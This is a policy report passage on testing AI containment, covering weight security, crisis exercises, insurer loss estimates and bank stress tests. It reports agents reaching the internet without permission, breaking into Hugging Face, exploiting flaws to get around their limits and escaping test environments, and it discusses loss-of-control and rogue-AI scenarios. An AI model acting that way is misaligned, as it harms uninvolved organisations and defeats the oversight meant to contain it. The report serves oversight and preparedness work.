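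Putting the whole duty on developers is also unreasonable. RAND's strongest attacker has 1,000 people and $1 billion, and a company cannot tap foreign communications, arrest spies or retaliate against another state. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third security level. Defences may well have improved since then, but every company would probably still fail a pass-or-fail test at the fifth level, and a regulator could hardly shut down the whole industry on that basis.

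A better approach would divide the work between developers and the government according to what each can do. Developers would have to defeat an attacker at the third level, and later the fourth, with penalties if they failed. Against the strongest states, they would have to slow the theft, detect it and call for help within a set time. The government would supply intelligence about likely attackers, help vet staff and take action against the state responsible. NSA hackers could play that state in the exercise, and examiners would record how long the company held out and how soon it noticed the attack. Examiners should also time the government's response, from the company's first call to the arrival of useful help, because raising the alarm within an hour would achieve little if help took a week to arrive.

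## What have crisis exercises shown about containing a dangerous model already in use?

Governments have practised for AI disasters mainly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions as an imaginary crisis unfolds. Officials had trouble agreeing on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. They also relied on the developer for information and often did not know what they could switch off. Real incidents in July 2026 exposed similar problems inside two organisations that run powerful models. No published exercise appears to have required a developer to withdraw a working model while examiners timed the withdrawal.

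### The main exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most relevant, the Robot Insurgency scenario. RAND ran this two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with participants playing the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

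The best response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. The government could hardly do both, but a few measures made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

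Participants in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines selectively. Private companies own most of them, and many come from abroad. Remote commands might also fail on an infected robot, so some participants suggested building in physical switches. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

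*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with more senior groups. Sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France each had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that had few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download. Any leverage officials had over FlowGPT's developer was useless against the new model.

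In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI caused a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten exercises. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help contain an outbreak but not the model.

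AI companies have taken part in exercises run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour session with more than 50 experts at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part. CISA kept the scenario secret. In a second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working with the government, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency wanted to improve information sharing and examine how companies respond to incidents. Those aims are closer to testing developers than RAND's are, but CISA did not set out to grade anyone.

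The Institute for Security and Technology has run an exercise on a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. In the institute's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played US government departments and had to act on ambiguous intelligence about what had happened at the company. As in RAND's exercises, the decision-makers were outside the developer.

### When does an AI incident become an emergency?

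In Europe, officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Developers lack agreed thresholds too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) offers one possible threshold for starting containment. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. The 26 deaths in the Robot Insurgency scenario would only just qualify. A threshold based on harm suits disaster relief, but by the time an AI system has done that much damage, it may be too late to contain it. Containment needs an earlier trigger, such as an agent reaching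 the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They separate the first two degrees by the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. This could stop officials from treating every malfunction as a catastrophe, but it is less useful to someone on duty in the first hour, who doesn't yet know how the event will end.

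### Facts from the developer, help from abroad

The European officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on whatever its developer chose to tell them. Some saw public funding and government contracts as a way to demand more information. Participants in the Robot Insurgency runs noted that most people with the necessary expertise work for AI companies, and that the government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks.

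International cooperation was too slow in the European exercises. Officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. The American participants wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis, because they expected building one in a week to be very difficult.

These findings deserve somewhat less weight because RAND built several of the difficulties into the scenarios. It withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted better ways to identify attackers. Running a scenario several times can show that different groups react similarly, but not that a real crisis would present the same problems. Nobody designed the events of July 2026, so they are better evidence of what a real crisis would involve.

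### What happened in July 2026

The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report contain enough detail to reconstruct the response.

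| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and decide that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system and restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
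| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the group of models mainly responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and others derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same group |

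OpenAI detected signs of a problem almost eight weeks before it stopped the tests, but its staff did not recognise how serious they were. The leaders handling the July outage did not know that the agents were communicating extensively. A tabletop exercise that begins by telling everyone about a crisis does not test whether they would recognise it themselves.

The case also supports the exercises' concern about attribution. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. It found out when OpenAI compared evidence with it. Most public information about the incident's internal details also comes from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the models' behaviour.

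After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Under a stricter rule it has since adopted, staff are expected to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule is close to a pass mark, and it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. It would have helped in June only if someone had classified that alert as severe.

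A week later, during a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes most of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agents did not escape from the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

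That is a good response time, but the activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. An examiner who measured the response time from the alarm would give AISI an excellent score and miss by far the longest delay, the time between the start of the activity and the alarm.

Both incidents involved models in research settings with some safeguards switched off. So did a smaller incident the same month, described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Withdrawing a model that millions of customers use would be a different task. The nearest real example is still Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June because of export controls.

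### The steps of containment

Containing a model takes at least seven steps, and no single organisation has the power to carry out all of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the dangerous behaviour | The developer, a deployer or a victim |
| Attribute | Investigators find out which model is involved and who is directing it | The developer and the victims, by comparing records |
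| Decide | Someone judges that the danger justifies the disruption | The developer's staff, or a regulator with the legal power |
| Restrict access | The model stops answering some or all users | The developer and the cloud companies that sell access to it |
| Revoke credentials | Passwords and keys that the agents hold stop working | The owner of each system that the agents can enter |
| Shut down | Every running copy stops, and the weights go into secure storage | Whoever controls the computers |
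| Notify | Victims, customers and authorities learn what happened | The developer, with governments warning the public |

The order of the response steps can vary. It makes sense to cut off an agent before anyone knows who is directing it, and to warn victims early if only they can cancel the stolen credentials. In July, OpenAI could remove accounts that the agents had created on its systems, but Hugging Face had to replace its compromised credentials itself, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on GitHub. A developer could therefore switch off its model in minutes while an attacker still had working passwords.

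Shutting down every copy of a model is difficult. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the models, but six days later they found another, little-used version. A large developer keeps many saved versions of a model, and a shutdown is most likely to miss the forgotten ones.

The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market. American lawmakers have considered requiring a kill switch, with a maximum fine of about $20 million a day. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the idea but points out that a developer could easily afford the fine if the alternative was to stop selling its model, so a court order would matter more. He also objects that the proposal would apply only once a model had earned enough revenue, so it would not cover new models on their first and most dangerous day.

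### Why nobody can recall published weights

The proposed kill-switch rule exempts open-weight models because they can't have a kill switch. When a customer uses a model through a developer's service, every request goes to computers that the developer controls or rents, and the developer can refuse to answer. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without contacting the developer, even if the developer deletes its own copy. A court can order well-known websites to remove the file, but it can't find every private copy, so a release is permanent, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns.

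Of the seven steps, detecting misuse and warning victims are still possible with open weights, but no developer can restrict access or shut the model down. Officials in the European exercises turned to protecting critical infrastructure, which is sensible but takes much longer than closing an account. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their countries' systems were, so they could not tell what to protect first.

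Developers therefore need to contain an open-weight model before releasing it, but they seem poorly prepared to do so. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models against four proposed evaluation standards. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Plans for losing control

Researchers had urged governments to prepare long before these incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) included loss of control among three scenarios for which the US government should plan. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear rules for escalating a problem, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents. After the July incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director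 of US law and policy at the Institute for Law and AI, said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The options left at that point are drastic. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which summarises a Vox article, reports that RAND has analysed three: using another AI to destroy the rogue one, shutting down parts of the internet, and setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

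Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on limits that developers and deployers can set in advance on where an AI system works and for what purpose, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do with them without asking. A company might let an agent read its code but not change it, or deny it internet access if the task doesn't require it. These limits also make a later shutdown easier, since an agent with access to three systems has fewer credentials to revoke than one with access to 300. Stix and colleagues think society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, so they also recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

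An examiner could check many of these limits without waiting for an emergency. But the limits depend on the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

### How close are the exercises to stress tests?

The RAND exercises have an author and a prescribed scenario, but they lack most of the other parts of a supervisory stress test. They have no pass mark, and nothing happens to a group that makes poor decisions. Participants often play roles they don't hold in real life. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare.

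This suits RAND's purpose of finding out what information, tools and plans officials would want in a crisis nobody has experienced. Grading might make participants more cautious and less willing to admit confusion. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with some of the missing tools supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. That could show whether a tool changes people's decisions, but not whether the tool works.

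Discussing a shutdown is a poor way to test it. A participant can announce that the company has withdrawn the model, and the facilitator will move on to the next event without checking whether the withdrawal would work. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* (2026), which advises government bodies that use AI agents, argues that an organisation must test in advance whether it can halt an agent. The same applies to developers, whose products have far more users.

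### What a scored live drill would add

In a live drill, a developer would have to withdraw a real model. Suppose a regulator secretly opens 200 test accounts, some with the developer and others with cloud companies that sell access to the model. One night, the regulator sends the developer a report of dangerous misuse, marked as a drill. The developer has 30 minutes to decide and four hours to cut off everyone's access.

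Staff decide after 25 minutes, and after four hours 194 of the 200 accounts no longer work. The other six belong to one cloud company, whose night staff did not know they were allowed to act. Two days later, examiners find an old version of the model still running in an internal tool. The developer passes on speed of decision but fails on completeness. A meeting would probably not have revealed the night staff's uncertainty or the old version. The regulator could add Mehta's proposed measures of triage and dwell time.

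Such a drill would not test the hardest part of OpenAI's incident, which was recognising the danger. To test that, the regulator would have to plant warning signs and see whether anyone noticed. The drill would also not show whether a model could resist being shut down.

The main cost is the interruption. If the model earns $10 million a day, four hours offline would cost up to

*$10 million × 4 ÷ 24 = about $1.7 million*

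and less if customers came back later or used another model. The harm to customers could be worse, since a hospital or a bank might depend on the model. The regulator could limit a first drill to 1% of users, who would volunteer in return for a discount, but that would not show whether the company could cope with withdrawing the model from everyone. A cheaper way to test a complete withdrawal is to use an old model that the developer is about to retire anyway. The developer would announce a two-week window to customers, and the regulator would choose the hour.

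Drills that stop training would need more care. OpenAI reports that pausing training on its latest models took substantial engineering work and delayed its research, so an examiner should probably hold such drills on a small training run.

Examiners would cost much less than a long outage. If 20 examiners spent three weeks on each of five developers, they would use 300 working weeks, or about six and a half years of one person's time. At $300,000 per examiner per year, that would cost about $2 million. For comparison, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Finding the examiners might be harder than paying them, because most people who know how to shut down a frontier model work for the companies the regulator would test.

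## Could insurers be asked to estimate the losses from a prescribed AI catastrophe?

A crisis exercise can reveal that officials don't know how to shut down a dangerous model, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the damage. The US Treasury obtains such estimates for terrorism every year through a data call, a compulsory request for information. It writes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers must calculate what they would have to pay. In August 2026 a Harvard professor and two co-authors proposed doing the same for AI.

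The method can produce a loss estimate for a disaster that has never happened. However, the estimate covers only what insurers would pay, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

### How the terrorism data call works

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, commercial property policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and insurers then began to exclude it. Congress created the programme in 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in many kinds of commercial policy, and the government shares the losses from a large attack. Once the whole industry's losses for the year reach $200 million, each insurer can claim

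*federal payment = 80% × (its loss − 20% of its premiums in the previous year)*

where the premiums are those from the kinds of policy that the programme covers. An insurer with premiums of $2 billion, for example, pays the first $400 million itself. If it lost $1 billion, the government would pay 80% of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million.

The data call helps the Treasury find out how well this arrangement would work in a particular attack. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes one scenario and publishes it as part of a long reporting form. The scenario is new each year (Federal Register, 2026). Each insurer works out which of its policies the attack would affect and estimates the total loss. It then divides the loss among its customers, itself, the government and its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). A contractor collects the forms and gives the Treasury combined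 or anonymised figures, which the Treasury reports to Congress.

Insurers have had to answer since 2017, unless they have less than $10 million of premiums in the relevant lines. In 2026 the response rate, measured by premiums, was at least 99.7% among larger US insurers and 74.1% among small ones, which do not have to answer the scenario question. No insurer passes or fails, because the Treasury is examining its own programme rather than individual insurers.

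### The 2026 scenario

The form for larger insurers in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet as it leaves Dulles airport on a Tuesday morning in June 2025. They blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The explosion is equivalent to 10 tons of TNT and hits 11 data centres and an electricity substation. Insurers must assume that it destroys everything within 100 metres, half the value of property between 100 and 300 metres away, and a quarter between 300 and 500 metres. They must also assume that 40% of the workers they cover in the area die.

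At the same moment, malware that the group planted earlier disables a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after 72 and the rest after a week. The average outage is therefore

*(18 + 36 + 72 + 168) ÷ 4 = 73.5 hours*

or about three days. Insurers estimate the income that their customers would lose, allowing for those with backup systems. They leave out ransom payments, regulatory fines and legal liability. The form even settles the likely legal disputes in advance: the Treasury quickly certifies the attack as terrorism, and exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure do not apply.

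The results, in millions of dollars, were:

| Type of insurer | Property and workers' compensation | Cyber | All losses | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign insurers without a US affiliate | 828 | 4,717 | 5,630 | 1,502 |
| Captives, which insure the companies that own them | 38 | 4,678 | 4,722 | 2,245 |
| Larger US insurers | 722 | 3,507 | 4,228 | 1,099 |
| Total | 1,588 | 12,902 | 14,580 | 4,846 |

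(The Treasury's figures for the two kinds of loss add up to slightly less than its figures for all losses.)

The plane crash accounts for only about a tenth of the insured losses. Captives earn 5% of the programme's premiums but would bear almost a third of the losses, while the larger US insurers earn 78% of the premiums and would bear 29% of the losses. A regulator would not have guessed this from premiums alone. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, produced losses of about $1.5 billion and no federal payments to the larger US insurers.

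The Ashburn total does not estimate the cost of one real attack, because each insurer must assume that the attack hits whichever cloud provider would cause that insurer the largest loss. If one insurer chooses Amazon and another chooses Microsoft, the total includes outages that would not happen together. This assumption makes sense for testing each insurer but probably inflates the total. Leaving out liability claims lowers it. The Treasury has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack.

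### The proposal for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. War games like RAND's produce stories about such events but no systematic estimates of the total losses. Insurers could produce those estimates, even without past AI catastrophes to learn from, because they have actuaries and computing power and price risks every day with their own money at stake.

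Carpenter and his co-authors think the government has to make insurers take part. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, runs its own disaster scenarios, but only 57 underwriting firms joined in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the 2017 data call. Carpenter and his co-authors also expect the exercise to be useful even if the loss estimates are poor, because a detailed scenario can prompt people to think of countermeasures.

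The terrorism programme costs the federal government an estimated $4 million to $7 million a year, not counting the insurers' own time. The Treasury estimates that the form takes about 90 hours to complete, so 100 large insurers would together spend only about 9,000 hours on it, or between four and five years of one person's work.

In other respects they slightly overstate the existing programme's strengths. Their figure of at least 90% for the response rate among relevant insurers is right for larger US insurers but not for small ones. They also write that the programme checks its catastrophe estimates against similar figures from the states. But the check the Treasury describes in its 2026 report compares premiums, so it could not show that an insurer had badly misjudged its losses in Ashburn.

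Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers could estimate losses from an AI catastrophe because the damage can be familiar even when the cause is new, though they accept that unpredictability may be the greatest challenge. An airline loses the same income in a cloud outage whether a person or an AI agent wrote the malware, so insurers could reuse much of their work on Ashburn. The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and reasonably so for pandemics. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because nobody knows how long the event would last or what it would damage.

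They also point out that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, yet it now has a thriving insurance market. On this view, we can't know which scenarios are workable until insurers try them. But the terrorism market recovered with a government promise to pay most of the largest losses, and no such promise exists for AI.

Another objection is that AI catastrophes could be too large, perhaps global, with one disaster setting off others. Carpenter and his co-authors answer that any policy for frontier AI will have to grow, and that a data call is a cheap way to start. That is a good argument for a trial, but insurers would still need a way to estimate a loss that would bankrupt them. The terrorism programme avoids this problem by capping insured losses at $100 billion a year. Neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays for losses above the cap.

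### The theory of "dark speculation"

Carpenter had already worked out a theory for such an exercise in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those people have observed. Analysts who rely on history see only the observed ones. Writing a scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, and underwriters can then estimate its probability and cost.

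The mathematics comes from insurance. If N catastrophes happen over some period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, then

*total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N*

Both the number and the costs are uncertain. If the cost of each catastrophe does not depend on how many there are, the average works out as

*expected loss per year = λ × ξ*

where λ is the average number of catastrophes a year and ξ is their average cost. In each round, an agency writes a scenario and underwriters estimate λ and ξ for it. The agency adds the result to the estimate for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the new total and starts again.

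The model compares this process with an analyst who does not write scenarios and has only a probability π of thinking of the danger anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate will differ from the one produced by the process by

*(π − 1) × λ × ξ*

which is negative whenever π is less than 1. Suppose underwriters expect an AI-driven attack on cloud providers once every 50 years, at a cost of $20 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of the attack would put the loss too low by an average of $300 million a year.

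But "too low" means lower than the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assumes that they average to zero. If the true expected loss in the example were $40 million a year, the analyst's average estimate of $100 million would be much closer than the underwriters' $400 million. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened.

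Because they worry about exaggeration, they also want scenario writers and underwriters to be independent. A writer may be drawn to dramatic stories and come to believe them, but separate underwriters can read the same stories sceptically and judge them extremely unlikely. In the model, this improves the estimate only if the underwriters become sufficiently more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they share the writer's fears, a regulator could end up restricting AI without good reason. This is most likely in the early rounds, when one frightening scenario has a large effect on the average.

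The model also implies that speculation is most valuable at the beginning, and that an agency should stop when another scenario would cost more than it is worth. These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate and that one does not make another more likely. The paper concedes that in reality a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row, and that a failed power grid could bring down the financial system.

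The Treasury's data call departs from this theory because the Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose but not how likely the attack is. Their answers therefore provide information about ξ but not λ. This weakens one of the arguments for the AI version. Carpenter et al. (2026) expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI, because insurers would give little weight to implausible catastrophes. But insurers filling in the Ashburn form are not asked whether the attack is plausible, and must accept the Treasury's assumptions about deaths and the length of the outage.

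The Treasury studies likelihood separately, by simulating the losses from cyberattacks across insurers' combined policies. In one simulation, ransomware spreads by itself through a widely used operating system. Together, the 61 insurers lose an average of $239 million a year, but $49 billion in a year bad enough to be expected only once in 1,000 years. The frequencies come from the modelling software, not the insurers. Underwriters could be asked for their own probabilities in an AI data call, although they would have little evidence to base them on.

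### How insurers treat AI risk

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of insurers' current exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that it lies in cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers priced without considering AI. Their paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sets out a plan for an AI insurance market, and its many co-authors include people at insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which presumably has an interest in such a market.

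Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Some also sell policies that cover these risks explicitly, but this early coverage is inconsistent. Insurers limit their exposure to widespread failures by capping payouts in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding, for example, large outages at the developers whose models customers use. These limits make sense because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses deploy, so one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes independent losses and a limit on the maximum loss among its six criteria for an insurable risk. A failure that affected every customer of a leading developer would fit both criteria poorly.

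Claims records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's. They still think large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and modelled catastrophes together.

They do not expect ordinary insurers to cover the worst risks, such as biological attacks or loss of control. One of their suggestions is a mutual, an insurer owned by the frontier developers that would cover them all. The government would pay for losses too large for the mutual. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement, in which ordinary insurance covers about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes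 after that.

A mutual insurer could answer an AI data call better than a general insurer could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers could lend it engineers, who would know more about the models than most underwriters. The law could also require it to search systematically for new threats, much as the terrorism programme makes insurers consider attacks they have never seen.

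### What insured losses leave out

Insured losses can be a tiny part of the total. In 2017 the ransomware worm WannaCry infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The U.S. Treasury cites estimates of $4 billion in economic losses, of which $60 million, or 1.5%, was insured. A data call would also miss much of the harm from a pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, which is 100 times the terrorism programme's annual cap.

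Exclusions make this problem worse. Suppose insurers estimate that an AI-driven cyberattack would cost them $10 billion, and half of them then exclude AI from their policies. The next year's estimate might fall to $5 billion, even though the attack would do just as much damage. A regulator who saw only the totals might mistake this loss of cover for a fall in risk. The form should therefore include insurers' estimates of the losses that their exclusions would leave with customers. Although liability is difficult to estimate, the form should cover it too, because lawsuits are one of the main ways a developer might have to pay for a disaster.

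The Treasury could try a limited version soon. Trout and colleagues suggest that it add a scenario about AI-enabled terrorism to the existing data call, which would probably not need a new law. A loss-of-control scenario would be harder to include. The terrorism programme covers only acts that one or more people commit in order to coerce the public or influence the government, so an AI system's accidental escape would not qualify. The programme is poorly suited even to ordinary cyber risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Treasury in May that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies insure, and it wants a separate federal programme for cyber risk (FDD, 2026). The terrorism programme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

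A data call could not replace a test of the developer, because insurers would estimate the same losses from a successful theft of model weights whether the developer's security was excellent or terrible.

It could, however, help a regulator to design one. The Ashburn scenario fixes how quickly cloud services return, and an AI scenario could fix how quickly a developer withdraws a dangerous model. Suppose the Treasury sent insurers two versions that differed only in whether the developer took 24 hours or a week. If the insurers estimated losses of $2 billion and $9 billion, the extra six days would add $7 billion. The regulator could repeat the exercise with 12 hours and three days to see where delay becomes expensive. The results would give it some evidence for choosing a time limit as the pass mark, at least for damage that insurance covers.

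## How are banks and other users of AI being stress-tested?

Supervisors already run stress tests on banks, so a government can test banks as users of AI without first passing the kind of law it would need to test AI developers. The Bank of England has the most definite plan. In 2027 it will use a frontier AI scenario to test whether financial firms can keep essential services running. Firms will take part voluntarily, and the test will not examine AI developers.

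### From "wait and see" to a 2027 test

The first push for AI stress tests came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose inquiry *AI in financial services* (2025) led to a critical report on 20 January 2026. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, the Committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and it urged both to start. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

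Parliament published the replies of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April. All three rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and argued that existing rules cover AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out its case in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the Bank's reply mentions research on whether AI trading agents would all act alike in a crisis, but no commitment to an AI stress test.

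By then regulators were paying more attention to hacking. In April, US officials met banks to discuss Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. In May, the Bank and the FCA joined in a statement to British firms. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to the financial system. The trade body UK Finance (2026) commented that cyber risk was not new, but that frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics. In October, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The new models probably influenced the Bank's change of plans more than the MPs did.

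The Bank confirmed the 2027 test in its next stability report, on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the AI scenario will be part of the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), which looks at how firms and the whole sector respond to a disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The authorities also planned a December exercise to test how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

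Unlike the capital tests that banks must pass, CORST is exploratory, and no firm passes or fails. The Bank of England invites systemically important firms to take part in rotation. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms in the 2024 test modelled the effects of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The results can affect standards. After a 2022 test in which a disruption corrupted payment data, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its "impact tolerance" for payments, meaning the most disruption it is prepared to accept. The Bank could turn such a tolerance into a pass mark by enforcing it on each firm.

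The process is slow. The Bank launched the current test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April 2026 and will publish general findings in summer 2027. If the AI scenario follows the same timetable, its findings would appear in summer 2028.

### Three different AI scenarios

"An AI stress test for banks" could mean at least three kinds of test, and a bank that did well in one might do badly in another.

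| Scenario | What goes wrong | What examiners could measure | Who could fix the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against a bank | Payments stop, or the bank can't trust its records | Hours until services and accurate records return | Mainly the bank, although software suppliers must repair their own products |
| Many firms' AI systems make the same mistake | The systems all sell the same assets or move deposits at once | How alike their decisions are, and how far prices fall | Regulators, because no single firm can see what the others' systems would do |
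| A shared AI supplier fails | Many banks lose a service, or receive bad results from it | How many banks suffer, and how long each can manage without the supplier | The supplier, although banks can arrange substitutes |

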